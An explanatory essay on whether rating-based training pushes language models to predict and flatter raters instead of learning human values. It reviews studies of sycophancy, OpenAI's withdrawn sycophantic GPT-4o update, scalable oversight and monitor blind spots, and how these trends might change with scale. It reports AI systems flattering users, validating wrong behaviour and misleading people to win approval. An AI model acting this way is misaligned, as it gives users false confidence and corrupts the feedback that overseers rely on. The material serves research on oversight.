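Optimising answers more strongly against the reward model used to train Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. The same reward model selected more truthful answers when the conversation included a request for them. It could therefore distinguish truth from agreeableness better than its normal scores suggested. This would be expected if the model represented both and training on ratings had given agreeableness too much weight.

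*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from October 2026, distinguishes warranted from unwarranted agreement. It measures how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the website Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The bias toward agreement was often largest where the user was right, so much of it was harmless.

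For false claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The bias therefore depends on who does the rating and what they are asked to do. Rewarding agreement is harmless when the user is correct, but a model might learn from many such cases that agreement earns reward in general.

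AI raters can also introduce the bias. In the same study, the researchers picked values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour flattery. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against scoring instructions that emphasised these values, and it showed about 3 percentage points more unwarranted agreement than when trained against instructions that played them down. They did not repeat the training with models of other sizes.

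### Flattery that people like

Most tests of sycophancy ask whether a model agrees with a stated belief. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured a broader kind, social sycophancy, in which a model protects the user's self-image. When asked for advice, 11 models offered emotional validation in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for people. The researchers also took conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and wrote a second version of each from the other person's point of view. In 48 per cent of cases the models told both people that they were not in the wrong, which no consistent moral verdict allows. Social sycophancy was also slightly more common in the preferred answers in preference datasets than in the rejected ones. The 11 models came from several companies and differed in much more than size, so comparing them does not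 isolate the effect of scale.

People often can't tell that such answers serve them badly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes experiments by Cheng and others in which flattering chatbots left people more convinced that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants still trusted these chatbots more and thought them less biased. In other experiments, users rated sycophantic answers higher in quality.

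Batista and Griffiths argue that even a perfectly rational user can be misled. Suppose a user believes that a rule produces numbers increasing by two, and a chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 as an example. If the chatbot chose the example to fit the user's guess, it provides no evidence about whether the guess is right, but a user who treats it as independent evidence will become more confident.

In one experiment, 557 people had to work out a rule from the sequence 2, 4, 6 and later examples supplied by a chatbot. The rule was that all the numbers were even. With the chatbot's default behaviour, 5.9 per cent found it, compared with 29.5 per cent when the chatbot showed random sequences of even numbers. The default chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. If users like these supplied the ratings, they would have no reason to mark the chatbot down.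 The experiment used only GPT-5.1 and didn't train it on participants' reactions.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's behaviour on too much attention to short-term feedback.

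The news article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the new reward weakened the influence of OpenAI's other reward models. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in trials liked it, and OpenAI released it. The raters' preference for flattery affected both the training and the decision to launch. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI suspected that the changes had acted together, so the ratings may not be the only cause. This case involves only one model, so it provides no evidence about the effect of model size.

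### Whether the feedback is at fault

One reading of these cases is that the models learned what the feedback rewarded, and that the remedy is better feedback rather than smaller models. Several results support this. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, their models became more accurate and misled people far less often. Restoring the missing passages had a similar effect on accuracy. Much larger models can respond well too. Wei and colleagues found that a little extra training nearly stopped the larger PaLM models from agreeing with false sums. On this reading, scale helps when the feedback is good, because a larger model needs little training to give an answer it already represents.

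However, a model that only predicted its raters would improve in the same way. If raters start reading footnotes, both this model and one guided by its value concept will start mentioning the warehouse. Less sycophancy after better feedback therefore helps users but is weak evidence about what the model has learned. The two models would behave differently only where the improved raters are still wrong, and researchers who correct the feedback usually test their models on the mistakes they have just corrected.

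## Whether the balance could reverse for superhuman systems

Most of the evidence on how scale affects the two concepts comes from questions that people can answer or look up. A model is superhuman at a task when it outperforms the people who rate its answers. Models have already reached that point in parts of mathematics and in some fact-checking. Training could start to favour a different concept beyond that point, either because raters make more mistakes or because one concept becomes harder for the model to represent.

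### A reversal with no change in the model

In the earlier bit-counting example, 2 per cent of 50,000 labels were wrong in ways a model could learn to predict, and predicting those errors saved 3,000 bits. Suppose rater prediction takes 5,000 more bits to specify than the value concept. That is more than it saves, so the value concept gives the shorter total description.

The company then has its model write about more complicated accounts, and the share of learnable errors rises to 4 per cent. Predicting these errors now saves 6,000 bits, so rater prediction wins, although neither concept has changed. If the company gives its raters an assistant that halves their errors, the saving falls back to 3,000 bits and the value concept wins again.

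The balance tips towards predicting raters when errors exceed about 3.3 per cent of labels, but this threshold falls as the number of labels grows. With 2 per cent errors, rater prediction is favoured above about 83,000 labels. A company that halves its raters' error rate while doubling its labels therefore leaves the balance unchanged. In real training the shift would be more gradual, since a model can mix the two concepts.

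### Whether raters can keep up

Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which people couldn't reliably judge for safety or for whether it does what the user asked. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how checking AI output has become harder. Older systems produced a single prediction that was right or wrong, language models write long answers with no single correct version, and agents take actions faster than people can review them.

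Harder tasks don't always produce more learnable errors. A rater who can't follow a piece of code at all may guess, and a model can't learn to predict a guess. Raters push a model towards predicting them when they fall back on a rule, such as trusting code with tidy comments. So the share of tasks that raters can't judge could grow much faster than the share of errors that a model can learn.

AI assistance can reduce those errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models.

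| Who checked the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people checking the sentences it was unsure of | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The best arrangement made less than half as many errors as the majority judgement of unaided people, 8.7 per cent against 19.4. A reduction of that size would reverse the outcome in the calculation if it also applied to learnable errors. Much of the reduction came from letting the AI judge the sentences it was confident about. People were more accurate on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, at 71 per cent against 61.

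Raters who saw the AI's verdict and confidence relied on it too much, while those who saw only search results and quotations did not. Even the search results and quotations stopped helping as raters gained practice. The study's correct labels also came from careful human raters, so the method hasn't been shown to work on questions that no person can settle.

An AI assistant may share blind spots with the model it helps to rate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable. In the bit-counting model, a shared mistake adds no pressure towards predicting raters, because the language model's value concept makes the same mistake and so matches the wrong label. The language model would keep its value concept, but the ratings would never correct the mistake in it.

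Research on scalable oversight, which studies how people or weaker models can supervise stronger ones, gives mixed results. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did better than either the assistant or people working alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites later experiments in which judges did worse with a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, than with two AI systems arguing for opposite answers. The paper proposes accepting an answer only if it passes a series of checks. A false claim with a one in four chance of passing each of five independent checks would pass them all about once in a thousand attempts.

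In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one model supervises another that is trying to defeat it. They rated the models in each role on the scale used for chess players. In three games, the supervisor's skill rose faster with general ability than its opponent's. In the fourth, which involved computer code, the opponent's rose faster.

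They then estimated how often supervision would succeed against a system 400 points stronger, a gap at which the weaker player in chess would score about 9 per cent on average. The estimates, which allow for a chain of intermediate models each supervising the next, range from 9.4 to 51.7 per cent. The highest is for a debate game in which a judge who guesses is right half the time. Success generally became less likely as the gap widened. These games are harder for the supervisor than ordinary rating, because the stronger model is told to win.

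More capable supervisors may not be enough by themselves. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found no sign that, among nine AI overseers, the more capable ones missed less, though a sample that small could reveal only a large effect.

### Whether the model's concepts drift away from ours

Gao expects models' concepts to diverge from human ones once the models surpass human level, which would make the value concept harder to specify. Something similar has happened in computer vision. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) compared image-recognition networks with recordings from monkeys' brains. Networks matched the recordings better as their accuracy rose to about 70 per cent on ImageNet, a standard test of naming objects in photographs, and less well as it rose further.

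The networks had also begun to rely on different parts of the picture than people do, such as backgrounds and watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to use the parts that people had marked as important, the match with the brain recordings improved, so high accuracy doesn't have to cause this drift. Ratings might keep a language model's concepts close to human ones in the same way, but they would also teach it how people misjudge answers.

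Language models show less drift so far. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) asked 20 people and five models to rate 766 words on ten aspects of meaning. Larger models' ratings were closer to people's overall. The biggest differences were in emotion, social content and whether something is alive, which probably matter more for values than space or time.

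*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) finds that different language models arrange sentences in much the same overall pattern but are less alike in which sentences they place closest together. "A good answer" and "an answer people call good" are presumably close neighbours, so the overall similarity is weak evidence that all models separate the two in the same way.

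Changes in training could increase the drift. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used only 3.75 per cent as much computation as its training on text, but OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning computation more than tenfold between o1 and o3. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of computation to use for reinforcement learning rises with the total. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain describe reinforcement learning environments as central to how leading laboratories train models.

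Much of this training uses automatic checks, so it doesn't directly reward predicting raters, but it can teach a model things that nobody has written down. As Christiano and colleagues argued, translating such knowledge into human terms may take more and more bits, while the size of a simulated human stays the same. Predicting raters could also become harder, since Binz and colleagues found that post-training makes models slightly worse at predicting people. Drift favours rater prediction only if it makes human values harder to represent by more than it makes raters harder to predict.

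People can learn some concepts that no person has thought of. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new concepts in AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself without human games. They showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four became better at finding AlphaZero's moves. But the researchers had kept only concepts that another program could learn, and a new concept of good advice would be harder to test than one in chess, where games have clear winners.

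### Whether people become harder to predict

Scale could also favour the value concept by making human mistakes harder to reproduce. In weak-to-strong experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors, but the supervisor was a small model, not a person. Research on reading does compare models with people. People read a word faster when they expect it, so the probability a language model gives each word can be used to predict reading times. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) describes how these predictions improve until a model has trained on about 2 billion tokens, then get worse. Larger models also predict reading times less well than smaller ones.

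Large models seem to assign high probability to words that surprise people. A model trained on millions of financial documents may easily predict "amortisation" where an ordinary reader slows down. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) found that larger models underestimated reading times for nouns and adjectives by more, probably because their predictions drew on specialist knowledge that readers lack. Michaelov and Levy argue that reading speed depends mostly on short runs of words, which models rely on less as training continues. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports that larger models are also worse at predicting brain scan data.

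These studies use the model's own expectations in place of a reader's. They don't test whether the model could learn to predict readers from examples, as it can learn to predict raters from ratings. The reversal suggests that a model can't keep using its own first impression in place of a person's. It would need a separate representation of what people find surprising, which takes extra bits unless the model already has one. Burns and colleagues expect future models to have one already.

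As a model's concept of human values becomes more precise, the model at first becomes more likely to use that concept instead of predicting raters, and then less likely. This invented example again uses 50,000 labels, and raters got 1,000 of them wrong.

| Model | Value concept wrong where raters are right | Value concept right where raters are wrong | Labels it fails to match |
|---|---|---|---|
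| Small | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Medium | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| Large | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The medium model's value concept fits the labels much better than the small model's. The large model's value concept is perfect, but it fits the labels worse than the medium model's because it disagrees with 400 more of the raters' mistaken labels. Improving the value concept therefore helps it match the ratings until it is about as accurate as the raters, after which further improvement mostly adds disagreements. A developer who saw only the results for the small and medium models would expect the fit to keep improving.

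### Why current trends may not continue

Some clear trends with size have already reversed. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a 2022 competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one task described in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), each prompt gave ten examples in which a person had made a good bet and won or a bad bet and lost. The model then had to judge the decision to take a bet with a 94 per cent chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6 per cent chance of winning 5, which the person happened to win. Taking the bet was a bad decision, but a model that had learned "winning means a good decision" would get it wrong.

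The examples contained no mistakes, but they fitted two rules equally well, just as ratings outside raters' blind spots fit both what raters would say and what humans value. Small models answered at random. Many larger ones did worse because they had picked up the misleading rule, but GPT-4 did well.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, retested the competition's 11 winning tasks on a model trained with about five times as much computation as any in the original tests. As model size increased, performance fell on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models can do an easier, distracting task, which larger models learn to ignore. On the four tasks where performance only fell, including one worked example in the prompt either stopped the decline or led to a rise at larger sizes.

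Gains from scale can also reverse. When models reasoned before answering a task in which completing a familiar phrase gives the wrong answer, accuracy rose with size and then dipped slightly in the largest model. Even where performance recovered with scale, the largest model often did no better than the smallest.

If rater prediction is the distracting task, a model might learn it at one size and abandon it at a larger one. The analogy is limited, though, because the correct rule for the bets fits every example, while predicting raters fits the ratings better than the value concept does wherever raters make mistakes. Further training therefore wouldn't necessarily lead a larger model back to the value concept.

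Even without reversals, the trends measured so far can't be combined into a forecast of when one concept will overtake the other.

| Source | What improved with size | Unit | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takemoto | Agreement with people on moral dilemmas | Distance across nine effects | 0.27 to 1,000 billion |
| De Marez and colleagues | Preference for the truth under pressure | Logits | 0.3 to 32 billion |
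| Hu and colleagues | Prediction of how groups answer | Score relative to an even split | 0.5 to 405 billion |
| Ziems and colleagues | Prediction of people's responses | Loss | 0.2 to 12 billion |

The units and size ranges differ, so the steeper line on a graph doesn't necessarily show the faster-growing concept. None of these studies tests cases where the model represents the right answer but raters can't check it.

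Parameter count may not be the best measure of scale. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compared 77 open models and found that the width of a model's internal layers was a better predictor of human-like concepts than its total size. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study in which larger models' apparent advantage in matching brain activity shrank or reversed after researchers controlled for the number of dimensions in the models' representations.

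### What mathematics can tell us about values

In mathematics, models already produce work that people can't check by reading. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a proof that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made with Claude and released as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. There was no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. The next day, the community that maintains Lean and its mathematical library certified the result, and Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes its announcement of "full confidence" in the proof.

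Superhuman ability doesn't have to reverse the balance. A proof checker is as reliable on long proofs as on short ones. If the reward depends on its results, a model gains nothing by predicting which arguments mathematicians find convincing, however far it surpasses them. The danger comes from superhuman ability on tasks where the reward still depends on what people notice.

Even in mathematics, people have to decide what to check. Torres lists four questions that the certification answered. Three were technical: whether the code runs through the checker, whether it proves the stated theorem, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The other was whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, which people could answer because the statement is short and precise. The checks don't show why the proof works.

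Values are hard to check automatically because nobody has a formal statement of what makes advice wise or a summary fair. A program could check that profit without the warehouse sale was 9 million, but not whether leaving this to the last paragraph misleads the reader. Automatic checks would catch arithmetic errors that raters miss, but not their mistakes about emphasis, tact or what the user needs to know. If a model did well on the checked parts, developers might trust it more on the rest without better evidence.

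AI can still help people judge work that has no formal checker, provided they can confirm what it finds. On the day the Lean community certified Alpöge's proof, a 940-page draft proof by a human mathematician also appeared online. Torres reports that within hours, readers using AI models had pointed out problems with it. An assistant could direct a rater to page 47 in the same way, and the rater could read the footnote. This works less well when the flaw is a matter of judgment that the rater can't assess.

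Outcomes can sometimes take the place of a checker, as when a patient recovers or gets worse after following medical advice. Developers could use them to correct ratings, but many outcomes take years to appear and depend on other things besides the advice. People would also have to decide which outcomes count as good, and they could make the same mistakes there as when rating answers.
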